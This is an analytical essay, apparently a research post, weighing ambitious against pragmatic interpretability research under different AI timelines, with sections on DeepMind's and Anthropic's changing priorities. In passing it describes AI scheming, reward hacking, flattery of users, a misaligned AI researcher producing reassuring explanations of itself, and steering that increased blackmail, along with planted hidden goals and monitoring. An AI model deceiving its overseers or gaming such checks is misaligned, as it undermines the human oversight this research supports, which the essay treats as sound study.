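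Models are also becoming harder to understand fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says one obstacle to near-complete reverse-engineering is that today's models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning, repeated exchanges and calls to other software. A full account of how such a model reached a decision has to cover thousands of steps, whereas the 2022 circuit covered one. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that the ambitious goals could be reached with time and investment, but it doesn't estimate how much of either they would need.

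Amodei's estimate of five to ten years is for an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Such a check-up could find these problems without a full understanding of the model, so his estimate is little guide to when anyone will meet Gao's or ARC's standard.

He based it on the field's recent progress. A year earlier, he wrote, researchers could not trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it, but by April 2025 they could do both. He gave particular weight to the results on circuits and to a test in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a problem planted in a model. He offered no calculation, and he runs the company that produced much of this work.

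The evidence since then has been mixed. SAEs disappointed Nanda's team, which also has doubts about how much planted-problem tests of this kind show. The Jacobian lens, however, is the sort of tool Amodei had in mind. It works on a commercial model, takes little compute to run and produces output that a person can read. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 falls years before the range Amodei would bet on, so it is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

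Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the field's success, calls the timeline "uncertain". The main reason for hope in its *On Optimism for Interpretability* is how little effort has gone into the field. The company's best guess is that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. Other areas of AI, such as computer vision, advanced quickly once they attracted more people and computing power. This is a reasonable argument that a larger field could do more than its progress so far suggests, but it doesn't show that more people could solve the remaining problems.

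If dangerous systems arrived at the same time as the automated coder in Halstead's August forecast, a diagnostic tool would more likely than not be too late, even if it were ready at the early end of Amodei's range.

### AI as an interpretability researcher

The most common answer to these odds is that AI will do much of the research, and it already does some. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* traces the idea to projects such as one in 2023 that used GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Anthropic uses an AI system to describe the concepts its SAEs find, since people could not label 30 million by hand. Nanda's team has made some of its investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, and Goodfire uses agents in its research.

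Fully explaining a large model would be infeasible without help from AI agents. At Gao's rate of one researcher-day per circuit, a million circuits would take 4,000 researcher-years, or about 27 years for Goodfire's 150 researchers. Amodei expects millions of circuits, and those in ordinary models would be harder to explain than the simple ones Gao's team studied. If AI agents could do this work reliably, the only limit would be computing power.

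But explaining circuits is only part of the work. Somebody also has to invent the methods, and some of that has to happen in sequence. If a share s of the lead time L can't be accelerated, and AI does the rest k times faster, then:

New lead time = L × (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If a line of research would take ten years and AI can do half of the work ten times faster, the lead time falls to 5.5 years. If AI did its half a hundred times faster, the lead time would still be 5.05 years. If AI could instead do 80% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the lead time would be 2.8 years. The share of the research that AI can do therefore matters more than its speed.

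AI labour also brings the deadline closer, because companies use it to build more capable AI. Suppose that, without help from AI, an interpretability method would take ten years to develop and the deadline were five years away. The method would be ready in time only if AI sped up interpretability more than twice as much as it sped up capabilities progress. If capabilities progress were 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, interpretability would have to move more than 3.8 times as fast.

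There are some reasons to think deep understanding could arrive in time. As Goodfire points out, researchers can run as many experiments on a network as their computing power allows. Experiments on small models need little computing power, so interpretability doesn't have to compete with the largest training runs. Some of the problems can also be scored automatically. For example, ARC has challenged others to estimate the accuracy of its 432-weight model at least as precisely as testing on random examples would with the same computing power. An AI system could make thousands of attempts, and a short program could grade them without anyone having to trust the AI's reasoning.

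Other parts of the research have no such score. ARC thinks one likely reason people have neglected full understanding of slightly complex models is confusion over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. Gao accepts that researchers will find flaws in their current measures as they improve on them. An AI system told to maximise a flawed measure might find the flaws faster than people do and produce many wrong explanations that score well. Choosing what to measure may therefore remain a job for people for longer than the rest of the work, and they can do it now. One commenter on Gao's post argues that current ambitious research might be useful partly as preparation for automating it.

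AI labour speeds up pragmatic work as well. An agent that can investigate circuits can also build probes, test steering vectors and look for flaws in a proxy task, and most of this work can be checked quickly. In the worked example, an ambitious project needed a 12% chance of success before an early deadline to match a pragmatic one with a 60% chance. If AI raised the pragmatic chance to 90%, the ambitious project would need 18%. But if AI became a very good researcher some years before the deadline, ambitious work would probably gain more, because its chance of success starts near zero and has much more room to grow.

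### Checking what an AI researcher finds

People would also have to check the results, which is hard in interpretability because the right answer is usually unknown. They could test an AI system on a circuit that people have already explained, but a system that had read the write-ups could pass without being able to find a new circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the 2022 circuit and lists the attention heads that earlier write-ups had reported. GPT-5 credited the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

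Explanations in plain language are especially hard to check. Tools that describe activations in sentences can express more than the Jacobian lens, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take more resources and sometimes make things up. Models' explanations of their own reasoning can also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by Anthropic's researchers showing that a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did so. Barez thinks that a system trained only to predict a model's behaviour may produce explanations that sound correct but don't help an expert catch a mistake. He would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts find errors and whether corrections based on it work. The standard is sensible, but his proposal is a research agenda with no results yet, and it puts human experts back into the process that AI was supposed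 to speed up.

The AI researcher might also be misaligned. A system hiding its goals would have a reason to produce reassuring explanations of itself or its successors. Developers would first need some assurance that the researcher is aligned, and Hobbhahn's plan relies on partial tools for this. Reaching deep understanding through AI labour therefore requires pragmatic work to succeed first, unless people can check the results mechanically, as they could with ARC's challenge.

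### Delaying the deadline

Ambitious work could also gain time if dangerous systems arrived later. In 2025, Amodei described AI progress as inexorable but thought people could influence the order in which things were built. He therefore proposed using export controls to gain a lead and devoting part of that lead to interpretability. Without a lead, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and thought their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He believed a lead of a year or two could decide whether an AI MRI "essentially works" in time.

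A delay of that length helps only if the method would otherwise miss the deadline by less than the length of the delay. In Halstead's August forecast, the chance that the automated coder has yet to arrive falls from 40% in January 2030 to 20% in January 2035. If it falls evenly between those dates, and dangerous systems arrive at the same time as the automated coder, a method ready in January 2032 would have a 32% chance of being in time. A two-year delay would raise this to 40%, because the method would then also be in time in the cases where dangerous systems would otherwise have arrived in 2030 or 2031.

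The November forecasts put much more of the probability in the next couple of years. If they are right, a two-year delay would help a method expected in 2029 a lot but do little for one expected in 2032. A short slowdown therefore mainly helps tools that are nearly finished, and for now those are mostly pragmatic. Ambitious work on a ten-year schedule would need a much longer delay, or a short one during which AI systems could do interpretability research while companies held back on building more capable systems.

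In September 2026, Amodei went further than export controls and called on AI developers to pace development itself. If developers can do that, the deadline is partly a choice. A university researcher can reasonably treat it as fixed, but the head of an AI company can't, because the company's decisions help set it. When someone at a leading company argues that there is no time for basic research, the lack of time is partly the result of how fast such companies have decided to go.

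Developers could also tie the deadline to a condition instead of a date, such as by agreeing not to let an AI system design its successors until interpretability tools had passed some test. This would guarantee that the tools came first if everyone able to build such a system kept to the agreement. But someone would have to specify the test, and that is difficult for the same reason Amodei gave in 2025 for thinking it was too early for governments to require AI MRIs: it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. Gao's strictest tests would be no use yet, because every current method scores zero on them and the pause would have no foreseeable end.

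Interpretability research can influence how much time there is. Amodei argued that because nobody can see inside models, it is hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, and so hard to rally support for doing anything about them. A tool that caught a commercial model deliberately deceiving its developers could delay the deadline more than years of export controls. The tool wouldn't have to explain the rest of the network, but its evidence would have to convince people with commercial reasons to doubt it.

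## Would the choice change if timelines were long?

A long enough delay, or a forecast as slow as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's, would put the deadline at least 20 years away. In the worked example from the argument for near-term tools, p, the probability of an early deadline, would then be zero, making ambitious work worth 1.0 and pragmatic work 0.18. Pragmatic work would be worth only 0.6 even if its tools kept their full value for 20 years. Anyone who chose pragmatic interpretability only because time was short should therefore switch to ambitious work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would keep most of its approach, so its reasons must include something besides short timelines.

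### Why feedback would still matter

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues argue that long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps, which researchers can check as they go. They distrust long-term bets without such checks and write that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

The team learned this from SAEs, after spending half a year improving a score without finding out whether the method worked. In his talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda said the research became far more productive once the team stopped asking whether it was on track to decompose a whole model and started asking what it could do with the technique. Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, also attribute the change to mostly negative results with SAEs. They mention short timelines when explaining a different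 decision, to work more closely on aligning current Gemini models.

The DeepMind team concedes that people who are confident in very long timelines won't share some of its urgency. It also accepts that someone whose goal is to understand networks scientifically rather than to make AGI go well would have less use for a North Star, but it would still want that person to test their insights on objective tasks.

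Long timelines would weaken the team's case in another way. The team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's models only if those systems arrive soon. If they are 20 years away, researchers could still get a quick answer from a proxy task on a current model, but they might learn little from it about the dangerous systems. The feedback argument therefore depends on timelines more than the team's claim suggests.

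### Two weeks to find something

Nanda's team leaves room for curiosity but recommends time-boxing it, which means deciding in advance how long to explore freely. At the end of that period, the researchers look for a proxy task that could show whether they have found something real. The team aims for good evidence within two weeks that a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign of progress. Every few days, the researchers also stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they are on an unproductive tangent. The team suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project, and extending the period only once if no proxy task has turned up.

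In one project the team supervised, the test came last. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model was decent at this too if someone supplied the "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it already had the skill but was bad at judging when to use it. They tested this by letting the base model write the answers and using the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

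The team thinks the most important discoveries might come from undirected exploration and that a strict time limit might prevent them, but it believes many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. Researchers who give up on an approach after two weeks can try another on the same problem. Research with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of network, should have longer limits.

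Invented numbers can illustrate the value of quick feedback. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of being right, and a team without good feedback needs two years to test one. In 20 years it could test ten ideas, which would give it an 18% chance of finding at least one that is right. If each test took only two months, the team could test 120 ideas and its chance would be 91%. With only five years, the slow team could finish testing two ideas and would have a 4% chance, while the fast team could test 30 and would have a 45% chance. Quick feedback makes a bigger proportional difference when time is short, but in this example it still makes success five times as likely over 20 years.

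This assumes that a right idea always passes the quick check. If good ideas often look unpromising after two months, the team will throw some of them away. In this example, the slow team does better over 20 years only if the quick check rejects more than about 92% of the right ideas. That rate seems extreme for ordinary research, but Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagree in part about whether the most important research is ordinary.

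### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

In his comment about Newton and Darwin, Ngo objects to requiring a theory of how research will help and to wanting it to be useful within ten years. He thinks the ten-year limit makes researchers feel scarcity and tension. Extending the limit to 20 years would reduce that pressure, but Newton still couldn't have predicted what mechanics would be good for. Ngo made the same point well before DeepMind's post, in an August 2023 comment on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

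David Bau, whose lab works on interpretability, uses Galileo as an example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In Bau's account, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own within days and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships 50 miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

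A reader complained that this made Galileo sound idle, when he had long been thinking about the great scientific debates of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected example supports Ngo's view that good research doesn't need a theory of impact, but it also supports the DeepMind team's view that research needs feedback, because Galileo had a definite question about the planets and an instrument that could quickly produce evidence on it.

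In his reply defending incremental work, Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, listed several lines of research that he thinks could determine whether a catastrophe happens, including monitoring models' written reasoning, AI control and interpreting reasoning models. In an interview with Wiblin recorded a few days after the DeepMind post appeared, he described his method as looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong over perhaps the next year, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning research. Someone with 20 years could repeat that cycle 20 times. Shah also thought that once AI began to automate AI research, an explosion in capabilities would probably take years, not months, so his preference for incremental work doesn't come from expecting a sudden explosion.

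Later in the exchange, Ngo made his objection more precise. He is sceptical of safety work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and of engineering that tries to make models more aligned without deeper principles. He wants more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success researchers could recognise in advance. He considers ambitious interpretability an attempt at this, but sees pragmatic interpretability as engineering that may drift into persuasion. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness could help developers fix their models, or it could mainly supply evidence for politicians.

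Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much academic work that most people would call science, so their dispute is partly about words. But they still disagree about whether incremental work helps on balance. Ngo thinks mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, are almost the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. He is unsure whether much of the rest helps, harms or has no net effect. Shah accepts at least a 10% chance that any given part of the field, including the scientific parts, will make things worse, but he expects the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. He suspected that they might also disagree about how far to avoid actions that could backfire. Longer timelines would not settle either question.

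Shah had assumed that anyone so doubtful about engineering must think catastrophe likely, so he was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the probability below 50%. His surprise is reasonable, because many modest improvements should help if the situation isn't hopeless. Ngo's position is consistent only if researchers are bad at telling which changes are improvements, or if the outcome depends mostly on things they aren't working on.

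### Does ambitious work have its own feedback?

Unlike Ngo, Gao accepts that interpretability needs measurable feedback and argues that the ambitious camp already has it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he points to his tests for explanations of single concepts (feature quality) and of circuits (circuit faithfulness). No technique yet passes the strictest versions, so researchers can keep tightening the tests for a long time.

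Gao adds that AI companies have made very rapid progress on capabilities with imperfect metrics and no agreed definition of AGI. Ngo interprets the same history less favourably. He thinks early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers put that aim on hold to improve scores that were easier to read. He admits that such a theory is easy to fit to the past. But if he is right, good metrics can produce fast progress towards something other than understanding.

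Gao also identifies a problem with incentives. A researcher who explains a familiar behaviour under a stricter test has made progress, but the result looks no more impressive than earlier circuits, so few people want to write that paper. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks. Their objection to the SAE score also applies to Gao's measures. A perfect score would be wonderful, but nobody knows how good an imperfect one has to be before researchers can use the explanation to catch a deceptive model. They also prefer evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. Finding an SAE concept that seems to represent evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than showing that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. Gao plans to start with tiny models, and they hold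 such work to a higher standard because tiny models may have quirks that don't carry over to large ones.

A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised the related doubt that researchers might find a valid explanation for every small set of inputs and still have no single explanation for the whole network. Gao's team explains one task at a time, so it could score well on many tasks without solving this problem.

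Task scores can mislead in the opposite direction. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the example of activation oracles, which could help with a task while making up some of the reasoning they attribute to the model. A researcher who looked only at task results might then assume the oracle's explanations were accurate. The critique argues that researchers should be honest about which measure they are optimising.

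The history of the field doesn't settle which risk is greater. In a discussion under *AI 145 You've Got Soul*, a newsletter from December 2025, one participant argued that mechanistic interpretability had received too much investment relative to other alignment work because its progress was easy to measure and to feel. A member of the DeepMind team was surprised that this participant also opposed the team's call for better metrics, since both thought researchers had too easily felt they were making progress.

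The two kinds of feedback can overlap, because DeepMind's proxy tasks may simply test a prediction. For example, researchers who believe that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests can predict that removing the direction will stop it refusing. Similarly, Gao's team correctly predicted from a circuit that longer lists would make a model close its brackets wrongly, which suggests the explanation was true. But the measures that Gao proposes aren't designed to show whether explaining brackets brings anyone closer to a safe AGI.

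### Jack Lindsey's approach

Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic takes an approach between these positions. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team chooses an interesting question or behaviour, then tries whatever tools seem promising until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pragmatic camp's favourite example, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

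Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot normally plays. Christina Lu and her colleagues explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They could then set objective tasks, such as using the direction to make the model harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have failed if the researchers had started by looking for proxy tasks.

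*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the model's hold on its usual character as somewhat fragile. Deliberate prompting can push the model away from that character, and it can also drift away during some kinds of natural conversation.

This is a good argument against insisting on a proxy task from the first day, but a weaker one against time limits, since a month or two is still a short exploration. The DeepMind team also thinks Lindsey's group can reasonably explore more freely than most, because its members are among the first to look inside new frontier models, have access to private training data, and are unusually good at choosing which leads to pursue. We also can't tell from two successes how many similar explorations led nowhere.

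A participant in an earlier discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, asked whether research needs a careful argument that works backward from a future benefit, or whether a promising idea and some feedback from reality are enough. Lindsey's method relies largely on promising ideas and feedback. It allows the freedom from advance planning that Ngo wants, but still requires findings to eventually pass a test, as the DeepMind team does.

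### Time left and quality of feedback

Work aimed at an early deadline doesn't always give quick feedback, and work that gives quick feedback isn't always aimed at an early deadline. People easily confuse the two because near-term tools usually involve both. For example, ARC can score an estimate of its 432-weight model's accuracy almost immediately, although fully understanding a large model is far off. Detecting lies may be urgent, but the DeepMind team doubts that researchers have a good proxy task for it yet.

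The table separates these variables. "Good feedback" means researchers can tell within months whether ambitious work is bringing them closer to an understanding that would help with safety.

| | Deadline in two to five years | Deadline about 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback on ambitious work | Mostly pragmatic, plus ambitious projects that AI could help finish in time | Mostly ambitious |
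| Poor feedback on ambitious work | Pragmatic | Open-ended exploration with tasks as a final check, plus a search for better measures |

When researchers get good feedback on their work, the choice depends largely on how much time they have. If feedback is poor, longer timelines give them more time to explore but don't help them choose a direction. Gao thinks ambitious work already has good enough feedback, while Nanda's team doubts it, so they could agree that dangerous AI was 20 years away and still recommend different projects. Ngo would want people to pursue deep questions even with poor feedback, because he doubts that anyone can measure the value of a breakthrough in advance.

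With 20 years available, the DeepMind team would need strong doubts about ambitious interpretability to prefer partial tools. In the worked example, full understanding is worth 5, so pragmatic work is better only if ambitious work has less than a 3.6% chance of success (0.18 ÷ 5), or less than 12% if pragmatic tools keep their full value (0.6 ÷ 5). The team hasn't given a probability of success.

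However, the feedback argument is mostly about how to do research, and a researcher could accept it and still aim for full understanding. Nanda and colleagues note that people can combine ambitious reverse-engineering with a pragmatic approach if they can show that their insights are true and important. With 20 years available, the two camps could test whether their measures agree by checking whether explanations with higher faithfulness scores are more useful for finding a planted goal or predicting when a model will misbehave. If they are, the pragmatic camp could treat Gao's scores as the evidence it wants.

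## How have AI companies and funders used timelines to set priorities?

AI companies have had to assign researchers even though the two camps don't agree on how to measure progress. In 2025, people at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic expected very capable AI within a few years, but the two companies set very different priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, while Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to invest more in interpretability.

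### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had spent the past year moving away from reverse-engineering networks as its guiding goal. The team had hoped this work would eventually help AGI go well, but in practice it had concentrated on getting closer to a deep, general understanding of networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concedes that it is giving up "in a strictly technical sense" but says it feels great about its actual goal of making AGI go well.

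Richard Ngo complained in a comment on the post that everyone in AI safety seemed to have given up. He later conceded that he had written in haste and some frustration, and that he should have made a narrower claim, such as that people had given up on the most fundamental parts of the problem.

The team gives three reasons for changing course when it did:

1. Models are far more capable, so researchers can study new questions by experiment.
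2. Ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's, has made disappointing progress.
3. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of written reasoning.

None of these is a forecast. Rapid AI progress matters here mainly because it gives researchers more to study. By late 2025, models showed hints of scheming and of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). Researchers had also become better at deliberately training such behaviour into models, which lets them test a tool against a known answer. For example, they can give a model a hidden goal by training it on invented documents, and so study now what might otherwise appear only in later systems.

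Short timelines are also one of the team's two reasons for wanting its work to pay off within about ten years. The team ends the post by arguing that task-based work is the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability, given the state of current models and AGI timelines that are "plausibly relatively short".

In a talk the day after the post appeared, Nanda explained the change by citing the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment, the team's frustrating work on SAEs and the new behaviours that better models made it possible to study. He didn't mention timelines. Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 account also put the change down mainly to the SAE results. Short timelines therefore seem to have reinforced a decision that the team would probably have made anyway.

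But whether progress seems slow depends on how much time is available. A field that needs 30 years to reach its goal isn't disappointing to someone who has 50. The team wanted results within about ten years, so its disappointment with ambitious work rests partly on an assumption about how long the field has.

DeepMind's company-wide safety plan is less definite about timelines. *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the plan's authors, covers "uncertain timelines" in its discussion of the plan's assumptions. Uncertainty about dates doesn't favour either kind of interpretability, so the interpretability team needed other reasons to choose between them.

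### What DeepMind's team chose to do instead

In a companion post, the Google DeepMind researchers describe interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. They therefore looked for ways to help that don't require highly confident explanations.

The DeepMind researchers' main example is a model that inserts a security flaw into critical monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, because they should raise the alarm only if it was scheming. The older hope for interpretability was to prove that a model was aligned, which means ruling out a problem anywhere in the network. The researchers want only enough evidence to explain one incident. They think this would be useful even to someone who wants AI progress to pause, because rigorous evidence would help people react properly to a warning.

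The new agenda also addresses the team's complaint that most existing techniques analyse a single pass through the network, which produces one word or part of a word. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, choosing each partly at random. In projects that the team supervised, researchers analysed the written reasoning itself. To find out how much one sentence mattered, they made the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached the right answer. An increase from 40% to 85%, for example, would show that the sentence mattered a great deal.

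This method doesn't explain how the network produces the sentence. The researchers describe a problem where they don't know how to reverse-engineer the model's reasoning, but they think progress on reasoning models is very possible.

In another project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang studied training data with a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that let a capable model infer it is in training. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked found the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept and removed them during training.

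Expectations about the speed of AI progress directly shape one part of the agenda. The DeepMind researchers want to invest now in AI agents that can do interpretability research, so they can keep up if AI capabilities research speeds up substantially. They say they aren't yet sure which tasks the agents will be able to take over.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei relied on timelines much more heavily, using them in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to argue for more work on understanding models. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and argued that because extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, researchers had to move fast for interpretability to mature in time to matter. Anthropic was "doubling down" and aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

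Amodei thought check-ups with such a tool were likely to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at the fourth safety level of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. He also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and he encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He warned that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions, and said competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain an advantage should invest too.

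Outsiders can follow part of what happened next because Anthropic publishes some of its safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists the current goals, and its *Previous goals* (2026) archives those it has completed, changed or retired.

| Date | What Anthropic said publicly about its interpretability goal |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 |
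| 19 February 2026 | Aim for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", as part of a goal due on 1 October 2026 |
| 10 July 2026 | Wider goal amended, interpretability part unchanged |
| 19 October 2026 | Wider goal retired, and no current goal mentions interpretability |

The wider goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The interpretability part of the goal was much less demanding than Amodei's. A tool gives a signal beyond behavioural tests if it reveals anything important that those tests would miss. To show that it reliably detects most problems, researchers also need to know how many it fails to find. For instance, they could plant 20 different problems in a set of models and check whether the tool repeatedly found well over half of them.

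Anthropic planned to try its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, which could have supplied some of this evidence. In October it reported that it had done so and published the findings, though "not as extensively" as it had intended when it drafted the goal.

The more modest interpretability aim was probably met. Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, interpretability tools detected signs that the model knew it was being tested, which the transcripts alone would not have shown.

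Even so, Anthropic marked the wider goal as retired, not completed. In the same update, it marked a goal on finding jailbreaks as completed because its automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. The interpretability goal had no comparable test, so it was never clear what would count as success.

Anthropic says it is retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment, and it promises to publish more of its thinking. It has also committed to trying not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether difficulty carrying out the work contributed to this decision.

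One difficulty was that interpretability tools had to be ready before each model's release. In February, Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the other parts of its plan for alignment assessments but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts. It warned that it might not have enough time to apply these techniques to a new frontier model before release. Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 nine days apart, so a tool that took a month to adapt to each model could easily have been late for both.

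Anthropic still calls interpretability an important part of its assessment methods, but its public commitments with target dates have changed. It first committed to reliably detecting most problems, then to finding something that behavioural tests miss, and now to nothing specific. The current roadmap neither repeats nor withdraws the 2027 goal.

### Timelines in Anthropic's other goals

Timelines influence the rest of the roadmap. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. Two are due on 1 January 2027: a system that investigates attempts to misuse Claude for cyberattacks with little or no human help, and comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development.

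In one security project, Anthropic faced the same choice between near-term and long-term work that interpretability researchers face. The project explored how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It postponed the project's first phase from May to September so that staff could focus on a long list of more ordinary security improvements.

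However, it didn't cancel the project. By October, five months after the work had seemed unlikely to be ready in time, it had built prototype environments, begun using some of the necessary controls and planned to run some of its AI systems in isolated environments in the near future. An organisation's estimate of a project's lead time can therefore change quickly, which is a reason to keep a slow project going at a small scale. This doesn't show that deep understanding will also arrive early, because security engineering is more predictable than basic research.

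In October, Anthropic also gave itself until 15 January 2027 to publish policy proposals for targeting the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to. It is thus using the same forecast both to schedule its safety work and to argue that governments may need ways to give everyone more time. Two of the five dated goals now on the roadmap concern policy, and none concerns interpretability.

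### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but its official view of interpretability is much harder to find. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and notes that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak offers personal views. It lists published agendas for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

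Gao's defence of ambitious work, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is also personal. When a reader welcomed the fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, Gao replied that the post was only his own opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. He comes closest to a timeline argument when he says that people who use pragmatic approaches are hoping those approaches will "last long enough". How long they need to last depends on a forecast, but he gives no date for AGI.

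OpenAI pays for ambitious work, including the sparse models that Gao and his colleagues built there, but this doesn't show that the company's leaders chose the approach because of a forecast. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is accurate, the mix of projects may depend largely on what individual researchers find promising.

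Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, wants to understand models for reasons that depend little on when AGI arrives. Its essay begins with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, a problem that OpenAI's tests missed before release. Goodfire argues that OpenAI had little insight into what it was changing inside the model.

A company could want to prevent such failures whether AGI was two or 30 years away. As a start-up, Goodfire also needs customers, which gives it a reason to build tools that work on current models even if its long-term aim is much deeper understanding.

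### What funders have supported

Funders could use timelines more systematically than companies do, because they choose among many projects and decide how long each grant lasts. Suppose a three-year grant begins in January 2027. If dangerous systems arrived at the same time as the automated coder in Halstead's August forecast, there would be a 40% chance that the grant would end before they arrived. The funder could still make the grant, but it should look for a project that would produce something useful along the way or would be extremely valuable if it finished in time.

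Funders' grants are easier to identify than whether timelines influenced them. Arb Research's survey, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for, names the funders of many research areas. Coefficient Giving has put more than $1 million into research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. It also funds work on shaping models' characters, and its interpretability grants support research into strange behaviour in language models.

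The UK government's AI Security Institute funds research on unlearning, as do Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation and AI companies. Arb Research also lists the institute's Alignment Project among the year's work on control.

These entries contain no timelines, payoff dates or grant lengths, so they can't show whether forecasts influenced the awards. Much of the research is on the behaviour of existing models. This would suit a funder worried about an early deadline, but also one who preferred subjects that researchers can study by experiment.

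### How many people do the work

The survey's estimates of staffing are rough. Its compilers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the survey's website, puts the effort in that area at the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full-time. The survey gives these figures for some neighbouring areas:

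| Area of research | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour through further training | Over 500 |
| Safeguards that run alongside a model, such as misuse classifiers | Over 100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 |
| Control | 5–50 |

The same person may count towards more than one area, and DeepMind's pragmatic researchers would gladly use methods from most of them.

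If Goodfire is right that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full-time, the pragmatic group makes up at least 20% to 40% of the field. This is consistent with the DeepMind team's impression that most interpretability researchers don't take a pragmatic approach, though many of the others may be doing basic science rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

Arb Research estimates that safety teams account for less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies it compares, and less than 1% at one of them. It also lists dates that companies' leaders have given for full automation of AI research, including mid-2027 and March 2028. Short timelines have therefore not led any of these companies to devote a large share of its staff to safety.

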